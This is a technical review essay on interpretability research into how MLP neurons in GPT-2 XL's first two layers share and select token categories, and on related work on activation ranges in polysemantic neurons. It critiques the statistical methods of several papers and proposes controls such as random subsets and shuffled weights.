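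Oh and colleagues found mostly the opposite. In their medium model, about five in six neurons had output weights that pointed at least slightly against the direction the neuron responds to. If such a neuron has a strong positive connection to a downstream neuron, the two should have slightly less similar input weights, which counts against the common-cause explanation. But the relation was weak in the early layers, and the first layer was an exception in some of their models. Training could also make a downstream neuron read both the embedding and the upstream neuron's output for the same tokens, so the trend in GPT-2 XL does not settle the matter.

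### Separating the two explanations

The most direct check is to calculate each term of the downstream sum for each token. The embedding's term, E, uses the same formula as the connection strength, with the token's embedding in place of the upstream neuron's output weights. OpenAI released lists of the tokens with the most positive and most negative values for each neuron, and anyone can calculate the rest from the model's weights.

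In the three-number example, with a σ of 5, the embedding of "allegation" contributes 6 / 5 = 1.2 to the downstream neuron. The upstream neuron from the first table contributes 1.4. With a bias of −2 and no other inputs, the pre-activation is 0.6. It would be −0.8 without the upstream neuron and −0.6 without the embedding, so it is positive only with both contributions. If a token would stay in the downstream category without the upstream neuron's contribution, the connection is not the reason the token is in that category.

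One would explain the selection by comparing these terms between the tokens the downstream neuron retains and those it leaves out. If "allegation" and "patent" get similar contributions from the upstream neuron but very different ones from their embeddings, the embeddings explain the selection. If other upstream neurons account for the difference, the explanation is what Pichat and colleagues call phasing. Removing one contribution from the model's computation could then confirm the calculation.

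Turner and colleagues did a similar analysis for one feature in their small model. The feature responds strongly to line breaks in certain kinds of computer code, and only weakly to some other whitespace. Its largest positive direct connections came from positions in the text, but position also affected the feature through attention, and the two effects almost canceled out. Looking at only the direct connections would therefore overstate how much position determines when the feature activates.

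Attention to earlier code tokens such as "public" activated the feature. Line breaks and other whitespace received similar amounts of this input, so it did not distinguish them. The current token's embedding did, by strongly suppressing the feature on other whitespace. The line break's direct connection was only weakly positive, so a list of the strongest positive connections would not have shown how the feature selects line breaks.

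For GPT-2 XL, pairs of neurons in the same layer would be a useful baseline. They cannot affect each other at the same position, because they all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. Any tokens they share must therefore come from common inputs. If connected neurons in layers 0 and 1 share no more tokens than same-layer neurons with equally similar input weights, common inputs are enough to explain the overlap. If they share more, and the excess grows with connection strength, the connection probably contributes.

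## Comparing the top tokens of connected neurons

Calculating every term of a downstream neuron's sum requires the model's weights and a separate calculation for each token. Pichat and colleagues used a simpler method that needs only the activations and connection strengths OpenAI published. For each pair of connected neurons, they compared the lists of tokens that most activate each neuron. The tokens on both lists are the part of the upstream neuron's category that the downstream neuron also responds to, whether or not the connection causes that response.

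### The procedure

In *The Process of Categorical Clipping*, Pichat and colleagues set out most of the method. With the labeling from their later work, it has six steps:

1. For each neuron in layers 0 and 1, list the 100 core tokens.
2. For each of the 6,400 neurons in layer 1, choose the 10 layer-0 neurons with the highest connection strengths to it. This gives 64,000 pairs of neurons.
3. In each pair, find the tokens that are on both lists.
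4. Divide the upstream neuron's list into retained tokens, which are also on the downstream list, and left-out tokens, which are not.
5. Measure how alike the tokens in each group are by averaging the cosine similarity of every two tokens in it.
6. Give each group a label that describes what its tokens have in common, and compare the labels with that of the downstream neuron.

Because of the cutoff at 100, a left-out token may still activate the downstream neuron.

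### From legal concepts to unverified assertions

The legal example from the beginning concerns upstream neuron 3721 in layer 0 and downstream neuron 121 in layer 1. In *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring*, Pichat and colleagues had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI language model, sort the core tokens of neuron 3721 into five clusters:

| GPT-4o's cluster | Some of its tokens |
|---|---|
| Legal terms | "patent", "liability", "arbitration" |
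| Accusations | "allegation", "accusation", "disputed" |
| Claims & charges | "billing", "claim", "charge" |
| Legal actions | "lawsuit", "sue", "embroiled", "litigation" |
| Legal roles | "defendant", "lawyers", "plaintiff", "claimant" |

The retained tokens, such as "claims" and "allegations", have the label "legal allegations". Another upstream neuron, 6356, shares "rumor", "infamous" and "notorious" with neuron 121, and the label for that group is "speculative claims". The downstream label, "unverified assertions", fits both groups.

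The retained group in this example may be less uniform than it looks, because many of its tokens are forms of the same few words, such as "allege", "allegedly" and "allegations", and the embeddings of such forms tend to be similar. Keeping only one form of each word would show how much of the similarity remains.

Some of the tokens also have several meanings, which the averages don't separate. "Charges", for example, can be criminal accusations or items on a bill. Pichat and colleagues argue that tokens with high average activations are less sensitive to context. That is plausible for "allegedly", which nearly always has the same meaning, but less so for "charges".

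### A subset based on spelling

The retained tokens of downstream neuron 28 have little to do with the topics of its upstream neurons:

| Upstream neuron and its label | Retained tokens |
|---|---|
| 3264, "lexical patterns" | "be", "beau", "bes", "bei", "beaver" |
| 4664, "categorical nomenclature" | "AE", "EA", "EE", "IE", "EEE" |
| 3555, "human-related categories" | "EE", "oo" |
| 5259, "linguistic elements" | "Die", "Bei", "Lie" |

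GPT-4o's clusters for neuron 4664 include countries, religious terms and family members, but the retained tokens, which the neuron shares with neuron 28, are strings of vowels. Someone who knew only those clusters would be unlikely to guess this.

The paper labels the last group "Germanic sound patterns", but "short capitalized tokens with two vowels in a row" describes the three tokens equally well. The labels differ on whether a token such as "Pie" belongs in the group, so one could test them by checking how strongly such tokens activate neuron 28.

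### When the labels fit but the tokens do not

Downstream neuron 49 is labeled "catastrophic phenomena". It retains "nightmare", "malware", "ransomware" and "qaida" from an upstream neuron for current affairs, and these suit the label. But it leaves out tokens such as "typhoon", "tornado", "wildfire" and "armageddon", which suit the label at least as well. Other core tokens of neuron 49 are "katrina", "havoc" and "catastrophic", so its category does not exclude natural disasters altogether.

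Another example is neuron 21, which retains a group labeled "enhanced modifiers", with "Hyper", "Super" and "turbo", from a neuron for linguistic elements. The tokens it leaves out include a group labeled "superlative terms", with "superhuman", "superpower" and "superior", and another with "extra" and "triple". The labels barely distinguish what neuron 21 retains from what it leaves out.

A label can therefore fit the retained tokens without explaining the selection, because an explanation must also exclude the tokens left out. A fair test would be to give a person or a language model the downstream label and the upstream neuron's 100 core tokens in random order, and ask which ones the downstream neuron retains. For neuron 49, a reader would probably choose "tornado", which the neuron does not retain.

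### How many tokens connected neurons share

Of the 64,000 pairs, 54,993 (86%) shared fewer than six tokens. Pichat and colleagues conclude that a downstream neuron takes only a small part of each upstream category, and call this categorical selectivity.

Their significance test compares these counts with an expected 3,200 pairs sharing fewer than six tokens and 60,800 sharing six or more, which assumes that 95% of pairs would fall in the second group if there were no selectivity. There is no reason to expect so much overlap, so the test statistic (χ² = 882,406) is not informative.

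A better baseline is two unrelated lists. If two neurons each had 100 core tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000, they would share on average

100 × 100 / 50,000 = 0.2 tokens

The probability that even one of 64,000 such pairs would share six tokens by chance is below 1%. Many tokens are probably too rare or too weak to reach any neuron's list, which makes chance overlaps more likely. But even if only 10,000 tokens could reach a list, about 30 of the pairs would share six or more by chance.

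The 9,007 pairs are far more than chance would produce, so strongly connected neurons often have related categories, even though most pairs share few tokens. This does not show why the categories are related, because neurons with similar input weights would share tokens even without a connection.

The researchers set the threshold at six so that their statistical tests would have enough tokens. The similarity results below therefore cover only the 14% of pairs with the most overlap.

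### How similar the retained tokens are

If a downstream neuron selects a narrower theme, the retained tokens should be more alike than the upstream list as a whole. Pichat and colleagues call this categorical reduction. They measured it with the embeddings of GPT-2 XL itself, of Alibaba's text-embedding model gte-large-en-v1.5, and of BERT:

| Embeddings | Retained tokens | All core tokens | Left-out tokens | Pairs in which retained tokens are more alike than all core tokens |
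|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | .537 | .399 | .394 | 95% |
| gte | .681 | .585 | .581 | 93% |
| BERT | .907 | .892 | .892 | 68% |

The first three columns of numbers are average cosine similarities. The comparison with left-out tokens adds almost no information beyond the comparison with all core tokens, because the left-out tokens usually make up most of the list.

Pichat and colleagues suggest that the effect is weaker with BERT and gte because these models' embeddings suit GPT-2's categories less well. But the effect with gte is hardly weaker once we account for its higher starting similarities, which leave less room to rise. The increase covers 23% of the remaining distance to 1 with both GPT-2 XL and gte, and 14% with BERT.

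GPT-2 XL's neurons don't use gte's embeddings, so the gte result shows that the retained tokens are also more alike by a measure external to GPT-2 XL, although that measure may partly reflect spelling and word forms. The result for a single pair of neurons can depend on which model's embeddings are used. For one upstream neuron of downstream neuron 3000, the retained tokens were more alike than the full list in GPT-2 XL's embeddings (.604 against .444) but less alike in BERT's (.855 against .889).

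The difference was statistically significant in 81% of the pairs with GPT-2 XL's embeddings. This figure is probably too high, because the test treats every similarity as a separate observation even though each token appears in many of them. Six retained tokens give 15 similarities and 100 core tokens give 4,950. One unusual token among the six affects five of the 15.

### Why any overlap tends to be more alike

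A more basic problem is that the items shared by two lists tend to be more alike than the items on either list, even when the lists don't come from neurons. For example, the words that appear in a thesaurus under both weapons and kitchen tools, such as "knife" and "cleaver", are more alike than weapons are in general, because they share two properties instead of one.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each token's embedding consists of a part that it shares with the other tokens on its list and a part of its own, unrelated to theirs. If the shared part has squared length s and the token's own part has squared length D, two tokens have a cosine similarity of about

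c = s / (s + D)

Tokens that are also on a second list share a second part. If this part is as long as the first and perpendicular to it, the similarity rises to

2s / (2s + D) = 2c / (1 + c)

The model predicts an overlap of .57 when c = .399, the average for all core tokens. The prediction is lower if all tokens in the vocabulary are already somewhat similar to one another. For example, it is about .50 with a starting similarity of .25. The measured value of .537 lies between these two predictions.

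So the retained tokens are about as similar as one would expect if the upstream and downstream neurons simply had different, internally consistent categories. They are still a narrower group, and that is enough for describing what a pair of neurons has in common. But the result is not evidence that the connection produced the narrowing.

### Do different embedding dimensions go with each group?

Pichat and colleagues next looked for differences between retained and left-out tokens along the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL's embeddings. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axes along which data varies most. For each pair of neurons, they ran PCA on the upstream neuron's 100 core tokens, using the tokens' embeddings and two further variables that marked each token as retained or left out.

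They then gave the two markers extra weight to shape the PCA "so it produces the desired factor axis". Because this design builds in an axis that separates retained from left-out tokens, only the way the embedding dimensions relate to that axis can count as a finding.

Across 950 pairs, on average, 36% of the dimensions leaned toward the retained tokens and 64% toward the left-out ones. In the two pairs the paper describes in detail, 26% and 15% leaned toward the retained tokens. Pichat and colleagues interpret the smaller share for retained tokens as another sign of selectivity.

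Which side a dimension leans toward depends on its sign. Multiplying one dimension by −1 for every token would move it to the other side without changing any of the cosine similarities. The split between 36% and 64% therefore doesn't measure how much of the upstream category the downstream neuron selects.

The relations were also weak, with average projections of about .06 for dimensions on the retained side and .12 for those on the other. If 100 tokens were split at random into two groups, a dimension would correlate with the split at about .08 on average, ignoring sign. This comparison is rough because the researchers kept only dimensions that the PCA represented well, but it suggests that much of the pattern could arise by chance.

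Such patterns are easy to find when there are far more dimensions than tokens. With 1,600 dimensions and 100 tokens, some weighted sum of the dimensions will almost always separate any two groups of tokens perfectly. The researchers' own conditions for a sound PCA include having at least 10 times as many tokens as variables, which here means at least 16,000 tokens. They acknowledge that their data only partly met the conditions, and they advise caution with the results.

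Shuffling the markers among the tokens and repeating the analysis would show what results the method gives when the markers are unrelated to the tokens. A stricter test would fit the weighted sum on half of the tokens and use it to predict which tokens in the other half are retained. Accurate predictions on the second half could not come from fitting noise in the first.

### What the t-SNE maps show

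Partly because of these problems, Pichat and colleagues also used t-SNE, which places points on a two-dimensional map so that close neighbors stay close. This time they left out the two markers. They used 1,610 pairs in which the downstream neuron retained between 15% and 85% of the upstream neuron's core tokens. For each pair, they mapped the upstream neuron's core tokens and marked the average position of each group.

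The maps include some convincing examples. Downstream neuron 10 retains the health insurance words "reimburse", "subsidy", "insured", "deductible" and "obamacare" from upstream neuron 3537. Neuron 93 retains "wiki", "tweet", "subscribe" and "encyclopedia", mostly words about online publishing, from upstream neuron 6010.

To get a general result, the researchers divided each map into four quadrants. In 87% of the pairs, the average position of the retained tokens was in a different quadrant from that of the left-out tokens. The researchers conclude that the two groups occupy different regions of the embedding space.

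Most of this follows from where the map is centered. *Convergence analysis of t-SNE as a gradient flow for point cloud* (2024) proves that the points' center of mass stays fixed throughout an idealized version of t-SNE. If a map is centered on zero, the positions of all 100 tokens add up to zero. If 20 retained tokens have an average position of (4, 2), the other 80 must average (−1, −0.5), in the diagonally opposite quadrant, and this would be true even if the 20 were chosen at random.

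If the maps were exactly centered and the axes passed through zero, the two averages would always be in opposite quadrants, unless they lay on an axis. The reported figure is 87%, so the axes probably did not pass exactly through the centers. If the two positions were unrelated and spread evenly over the quadrants, they would be in different quadrants in 75% of pairs. Without knowing how the maps were centered, we cannot tell whether the 87% reflects any real separation.

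The distance between the two averages would be more informative if one compared it with the distance for random groups of the same size. Even then, distances on a t-SNE map are a poor guide to distances in the original data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that data with strong clusters and data with almost none can produce exactly the same map.

Their proof rests on how t-SNE treats distances. For each point i, it converts the distance d to every other point j into a share:

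p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

σᵢ sets the width of point i's neighborhood. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels, leaving the shares and the possible maps unchanged. With a large enough C, all the original distances become nearly equal, so hardly any cluster structure remains.

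Bergam and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that sufficiently separated clusters appear as clusters on the map. A t-SNE map can therefore suggest a grouping, such as the health insurance words, but measuring how distinct the group is requires using the original 1,600 dimensions.

### Subsets from different upstream neurons

Pichat and colleagues also compared the groups of tokens that one downstream neuron retains from different upstream neurons. They found an average cosine similarity of .453 across 9,463 comparisons, with 72% below .5. They call this partial confluence, meaning that the groups are similar but not the same.

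The value is between the .399 for all core tokens of an upstream neuron and the .537 within a retained group. So on average, tokens in two groups from different upstream neurons are slightly more alike than the tokens on a single upstream list. There are two ordinary reasons for this similarity. All these tokens are core tokens of the same downstream neuron, so they should have something in common anyway. The groups can also share tokens, as with "claim" and "allegedly" in the legal example, and shared tokens bring the two groups closer even if the study leaves out comparisons of a token with itself.

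The cutoff of .5 is arbitrary. Comparing the groups with random groups from the same downstream list would show whether the upstream neurons contribute distinct themes. If they do, tokens from one upstream neuron should be more alike than tokens from several.

The 9,463 comparisons are also only about 3% of the possible ones. Ten upstream neurons form 45 pairs, so 6,400 downstream neurons allow 288,000 comparisons, but the rest had fewer than six tokens in at least one group.

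### How far apart upstream and downstream clusters are

The last measurement compares whole categories. Pichat and colleagues had GPT-4o divide each neuron's core tokens into five clusters, and then compared every upstream cluster with every downstream cluster in connected pairs. For each comparison they calculated

d = average similarity between the upstream and downstream clusters − average similarity within the upstream cluster

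The average of d over 138,367 comparisons was −.142, and 99.8% of the average values were negative. The researchers conclude that layer 1 divides up the vocabulary differently from layer 0. They call this difference categorical distancing.

A negative d is almost inevitable, though, because tokens in a sensible cluster are more like one another than like tokens elsewhere. Suppose a downstream neuron had exactly the same core tokens and clusters as its upstream neuron. Five of the 25 comparisons would match a cluster with itself, giving d = 0, and the other 20 would match different clusters. If the average similarity is .5 within clusters and .35 between them, d is −.15 in those 20 comparisons and −.12 on average across all 25. Two identical categories would then get nearly the same result as the neurons in GPT-2 XL.

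For their second and better measure, the researchers counted the tokens that each upstream cluster shared with each downstream cluster, and found an average of .349. If the two neurons had identical lists and every token belonged to a cluster, the average would be 4, because 100 shared tokens would be spread over 25 comparisons. Random lists would give less than .01. The categories of connected neurons therefore overlap much more than they would by chance, but they are far from identical. The counts of shared tokens in whole lists had already shown this.

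Only 4,692 of the 6,400 downstream neurons met the study's minimum of six tokens per cluster. If GPT-4o had placed all 100 tokens of a neuron in five clusters, at least one cluster would have had 20 or more, so every downstream neuron with a usable upstream neuron should have met the minimum. Either GPT-4o left many tokens out or the clusters were missing for some neurons, so the results may not represent the whole layer.

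### The controls that would help

Three controls would separate the explanations for the similarity of retained tokens:

| Control | How to do it | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets of equal size | Draw many random groups from the upstream neuron's core tokens, each as large as the retained group | Chance differences in small groups |
| Matched downstream neurons | Use layer-1 neurons with similar categories but connection strengths near zero | The effect of overlapping any two consistent lists |
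| Shuffled weights | Randomly reorder the weights in the two MLP layers, keep the trained embeddings, and repeat the whole procedure | Patterns that come from the embeddings alone |

Random subsets are the easiest control but also the weakest. On average they have the same similarity as the full upstream list, so comparing retained tokens with them cannot rule out that the overlap of any two lists would also be more similar than the full list. They are useful for replacing the significance test that treats similarities as independent.

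Comparing connected neurons with matched ones addresses the main objection. For neurons 3721 and 121, one would look for another layer-1 neuron that responds to claims and rumors but has almost no direct connection to neuron 3721. One cannot match neurons by their core tokens, because two downstream neurons with the same list share the same tokens with every upstream neuron. One could instead match them by the average embeddings of their lists. If connected neurons share more tokens with neuron 3721 than matched ones do, the connection is more likely to matter.

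With shuffled weights, the neurons would still respond to some directions in the embedding space more than others. Their top tokens might therefore still be alike, and the tokens in the overlaps even more so. If the whole procedure gave similar results for such a network, the results would mostly reflect how GPT-2 XL's embeddings are arranged rather than how its MLP layers were trained.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends controls of this kind for all research on the internals of neural networks. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent brain responses from a standard analysis. The paper reports a similar effect in a BERT model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations predicted, with better than trivial accuracy, whether film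 reviews were positive.

Such controls can require little computation. When a test compares a result with B randomized versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below .05. For the GPT-2 XL data, shuffling the retained and left-out markers does not require running the model again.

Pichat and colleagues present their work as exploratory and describe several examples as illustrations only. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses from its framework, so the missing controls are less of a fault in a first study than in a test of a hypothesis. The missing controls matter more when later papers, such as *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, treat categorical reduction or distancing as established and build further explanations on them.

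### Does the network construct the subset or find it?

Pichat and colleagues claim that a downstream neuron constructs a group of similar tokens rather than selecting one that already existed. They describe the retained tokens as belonging to a "fabricated homogeneous categorical segment". The idea comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that people form abstract concepts by reorganizing the results of their own mental activity, as well as by noticing properties of objects.

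Pichat and colleagues' main example is the group "legal allegations". Its tokens come from more than one of the five clusters in neuron 3721's category, so they conclude that neuron 121 has created a new division.

A problem with the five clusters is that they come from GPT-4o's sorting and, as the researchers acknowledge, are not intrinsic divisions of meaning. The researchers also fixed the number at five. The retained tokens they name seem to come mainly from "accusations" and "claims & charges", two clusters that another sorting could easily have merged. If GPT-4o had made four clusters, one might have been "legal allegations", without any change in GPT-2 XL.

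A group that cuts across GPT-4o's clusters thus shows that the two models divide the tokens differently, but not which division, if either, existed in GPT-2 XL before layer 1.

The researchers also argue from the PCA, which found only weak relations between the retained tokens and single embedding dimensions. They see this as a sign that the downstream neuron recombines the dimensions in an original way. But a property can be clearly present in the embeddings without being visible in any one dimension. If it were spread evenly over 1,600 unrelated dimensions, each would have a correlation of only 1/√1,600 = .025 with it.

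Their similarity results point the other way. The retained tokens are already more alike than the rest in the embeddings, before either MLP layer acts. To that extent, the downstream neuron responds to an existing similarity.

How distinct the group was beforehand is a further question, which the silhouette score can help to answer. Bergam and colleagues use this score to measure how well clusters are separated. If a is a point's average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is

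(b − a) / max(a, b)

It is close to 1 for a well-separated group and close to 0 when there is no clear boundary.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of the scores. If a retained group has 10 tokens, the averages of .537, .394 and .399 imply that the average similarity between a retained and a left-out token is about .41. If distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, a is .46 and b is .59 for a typical retained token, so its score is about .2. A typical left-out token scores slightly below zero, because left-out tokens are a little more similar to the retained tokens than to one another.

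The typical retained group therefore seems to be a somewhat denser part of the upstream category, without a clear gap around it. This supports a modest version of the claim, in which the embeddings already contain the similarity but the downstream neuron's weights and bias determine where the boundary falls. Some groups, such as the words about health insurance, may be much more distinct than average.

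One could test the stronger claim by clustering each upstream list without using the downstream neuron, trying several methods and numbers of clusters. If a group such as "legal allegations" kept appearing, it would be unlikely that neuron 121 had created it. If no method recovered the retained tokens better than it recovered random groups of the same size, it would be more plausible that neuron 121 had constructed the group.

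No such test would settle the philosophical part of the dispute. Following the constructivist Ernst von Glasersfeld, Pichat and colleagues also argue that categories do not exist in the world independently of a system that uses them, because we can compare a representation with the world only through another representation. Someone could accept this about the world and still think that neuron 121's group was already present in the embeddings, which are a product of training and which researchers can inspect directly.

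## Whether activation levels separate the subsets

An upstream neuron passes on only one number per token, but a downstream neuron could use that number to select a subset if the subset had its own range of activations. Suppose neuron 3721 had activations above 3 on allegation words and below 3 on all other legal words. Neuron 121 could then pick out the allegation words without input from any other neuron.

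### What a downstream neuron can do with a band

A single connection can select a band of activation levels only if the band is at the top or bottom of the range, because the connection can pass only the tokens above some cutoff or only those below one. A positive weight can select a top band, and a negative weight can select a bottom band. However, a bottom band includes most of the vocabulary, because most tokens barely activate the upstream neuron.

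A band in the middle needs another input. Suppose neuron B responds to the same tokens as neuron A but has a higher threshold, so that its activation is a − 3 when a is above 3 and zero otherwise. A downstream neuron with weights of 1 for A and −2 for B and a bias of −2 then responds only to activations of A between 2 and 4:

| Activation of A | Activation of B | Downstream pre-activation |
|---|---|---|
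| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 |

So even if every subset had its own band, a downstream neuron could select only the top one through a single positive connection.

### Ranges for different kinds of text

The main evidence for bands comes from *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that each concept a polysemantic neuron responds to has a characteristic range of activations. The 2026 revision covers BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. The paper uses "neuron" to mean one number in the vector that a layer passes on, which in GPT-2 and Llama is one coordinate of the residual stream, rather than a neuron in an MLP layer.

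The concepts are mostly labels for whole texts. One dataset, AG News, sorts news items into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Another, DBpedia, has 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry, and three more label texts by sentiment or emotion. For each text, the researchers recorded the activations at one position near the end of the model, such as the position where GPT-2 predicts the label. They then calculated each neuron's mean activation μ and standard deviation σ for each class, and assigned the class this range:

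μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

If the activations follow a normal distribution, the range contains about 99% of them. Their distribution is close to normal. In Llama, for at least 91% of neurons in every dataset, the cumulative distribution never differed from a normal one by more than 10 percentage points. But this doesn't show whether activation levels separate the classes, since two classes can have identical normal distributions.

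In one Llama neuron, the classes seem to occupy successive ranges of activation. Within the activation range for science and technology, texts near the middle were about microprocessors and other core technology. Texts near the top mixed technology with business, such as pricing plans for Wi-Fi, and those near the bottom brought in sports and world news. Core technology would then occupy a middle band, which a later neuron could not isolate through one connection.

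How much the ranges overlap varies a great deal. The abstract calls the overlap "minimal", but an appendix gives these figures for pairs of classes:

| Model and dataset | Pairs that overlap by less than 25% | Pairs that overlap by more than 75% |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, DBpedia | 86% | 4% |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-2, AG News | 23% | 24% |
| Llama, AG News | 18% | 28% |
| Llama, emotions | 4% | 42% |

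A follow-up from the same group measured separation in Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, gave each neuron the score

S = √(I / log₂ k)

Here k is the number of classes and I is the number of bits of information that one activation gives about the class, if all classes are equally common. The score is 0 if the classes have identical distributions and 1 if they do not overlap. The model's ordinary neurons had average scores between .31 and .41 on five datasets. A neuron with a score of .35 provides .35², or about 12%, of the information needed to identify the class. Its activation makes some classes more likely, but is rarely enough to identify the class.

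### Altering one range at a time

To test whether the ranges matter, Haider and colleagues tried to make the models fail on one class without affecting the others. They chose the half of GPT-2's neurons, and the 30% of Llama's, with the highest average activation for the target class, ignoring sign. They compared setting these neurons to zero on every input with setting each one to zero only when its activation fell within the range for the target class.

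The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost:

| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neuron | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBpedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

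Altering only the activation range did nearly as much damage to the target class as altering the whole neuron, and less to the other classes. It also did less harm to general language ability. Llama's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 7.0 to 12.8 when the researchers zeroed the whole neurons chosen for AG News, but to 8.0 when they zeroed just the ranges.

Part of this follows from the design. The range covers nearly all of the target class's activations, so the two versions do almost the same thing on target texts. On other texts, the range version changes only some of the activations that the whole-neuron version changes, so it should usually do less damage, as long as the classes' activations differ somewhat.

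This can happen even when the classes' activation ranges overlap. If two classes have the same standard deviation and their means are two standard deviations apart, the range for one contains about 69% of the other's activations. If the means are one standard deviation apart, it contains about 93%. This overlap probably helps explain why Llama still lost 48 to 66 points on the other classes.

Fereidouni and colleagues later replaced the fixed range with a gradual rule. For each activation, they estimated the probability that it came from the target class and reduced the activation by that proportion. For example, if an activation of 4 has a 75% chance of coming from the target class, the rule reduces it to 1. Of the methods they compared, this one raised perplexity least. It suits overlapping distributions better than a boundary does because it uses the activation as evidence about the class.

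In both studies, a program outside the model checks the activation and determines whether to change it. The experiments therefore show that activations carry information about the class, but not that any later neuron uses a range of activation values to select the class.

### Scattered tokens in GPT-2 XL

Pichat and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the first two MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. They expected the tokens that a downstream neuron retains to be scattered across the upstream neuron's activations, because the selection also depends on other upstream neurons. In *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring*, Pichat and colleagues tested this with an index:

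d = average distance between the activations of two retained tokens − first quartile of the distances between any two of the 100 core tokens

The first quartile is the value that a quarter of the distances fall below. A positive d means that retained tokens are, on average, further apart than the closest quarter of all pairs, which the researchers interpret as dispersion.

They calculated the index for the 9,007 pairs of neurons that share at least six tokens. It averaged .331 for activations in the upstream neuron and .432 for those in the downstream neuron, and about 88% of the values were positive in each case. They conclude that retained tokens do not occupy a continuous range of activations in either neuron.

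However, a random subset would usually have a positive index too. Two tokens in a random subset are, on average, as far apart as two tokens in the whole list, and that average distance is normally well above the first quartile of distances. For example, if 100 activations are evenly spread from 1 to 3, the average distance is about .67 and the first quartile about .27, so random subsets have an average index of about .40.

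The index can also fail to detect a perfect top band. A neuron's core tokens often thin out at high activations, where a few tokens lie far above the rest. Suppose they thin out exponentially, with an average distance of .5 between tokens. The first quartile is then about .14, so random subsets have an average index of .36. In an exponential distribution, the values above any cutoff are as spread out as the whole distribution. So if the downstream neuron retained exactly the ten most active tokens, the expected index would also be .36, even though activation level alone would explain the selection.

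By this standard, 88% is a rather low share of positive values. About 99% of random six-token subsets would have a positive index if activations were evenly spread, and about 98% if they were exponentially distributed. The share would be even higher for larger subsets. If the real activations have roughly similar distributions, retained tokens are bunched together, rather than dispersed, more often than chance would predict.

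Pichat and colleagues' significance test compares the 88% with an even split between positive and negative values, so it doesn't address this problem. A better comparison would be with random subsets of the same upstream list. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) build a similar chance baseline into their measure of whether a neuron's top inputs form distinct clusters.

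### Activation level and meaning

In a second study by the group, *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) leave out the downstream neuron and examine whether a neuron activates at different levels for different meanings within its category. They use "intra-neuronal attention" for a neuron's supposed ability to mark out part of its category by activation level.

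The study divided each neuron's core tokens into five clusters, once by embedding similarity and once with GPT-4. It kept only neurons with enough tokens in every cluster, about 2,000 per layer. The clusters differed significantly in average activation in 18–21% of these neurons in layer 0 and 30–31% in layer 1. Chance would produce about 5%, so activation level and meaning are related in some neurons, but the test found no significant difference in most.

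The researchers also ranked the clusters by average activation and found that the lowest and highest averages were .8 to 1.1 standard deviations apart. Some gap is inevitable between the top and bottom of a ranking. If one divided 100 tokens at random into five groups of 20, the lowest and highest averages would still be about half a standard deviation apart. The observed gap is larger, although unequal cluster sizes would account for some of the excess.

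The gap in raw activation for clusters based on embeddings was .24 in layer 0 and .52 in layer 1. This suggests that activations are more spread out in layer 1, which may be why the dispersion index was higher there.

Next, Pichat and colleagues took the lowest and highest activation in each of GPT-4's clusters and counted how many clustered tokens fell between them. On average, this range contained 4.5 to 5.1 times as many tokens as the cluster. Random groups of 20 tokens would give a ratio of about 4.6, so the clusters overlap about as much as random groups do. The measure is crude, because a single unusual token can stretch a cluster's range across most of the list. Still, the result is strong evidence against the idea that each cluster has its own separate range of activations.

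Finally, they started from activation instead of meaning. They divided each neuron's core tokens into quarters by activation and measured the average cosine similarity within each quarter:

| Quarter of the core tokens | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest activations | .349 | .375 |
| Second | .354 | .383 |
| Third | .364 | .396 |
| Highest activations | .393 | .426 |

The most active tokens are slightly more alike, and most of the increase in similarity comes in the top quarter. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* had found the same pattern for tokens next to each other in the ranking. Their similarity hardly changed over the 40 lowest ranks and rose fastest over the top 20. Within single neurons the trend was weak, with an average rank correlation of .10 in layer 0 and .13 in layer 1. The trend was statistically significant in only 33% of neurons in layer 0 and 40% in layer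 1.

The 2025 study calls the relationship "tenuous" and limits it to very high activations. As in the weapons example, the most active tokens may be those that get support from several upstream neurons. A neuron in the next layer could then select them by their high activation through one positive connection.

### How far the results conflict

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things:

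| | Haider and colleagues | Pichat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Single numbers in the vector a layer passes on | MLP neurons |
| Layers | Mainly near the end of the model | The first two of 48 |
| Inputs | Mostly whole texts | Single tokens, averaged over their contexts |
| Groups | Labeled classes | Retained tokens or clusters of similar tokens |
| Activations | The whole distribution | The 100 highest averages |

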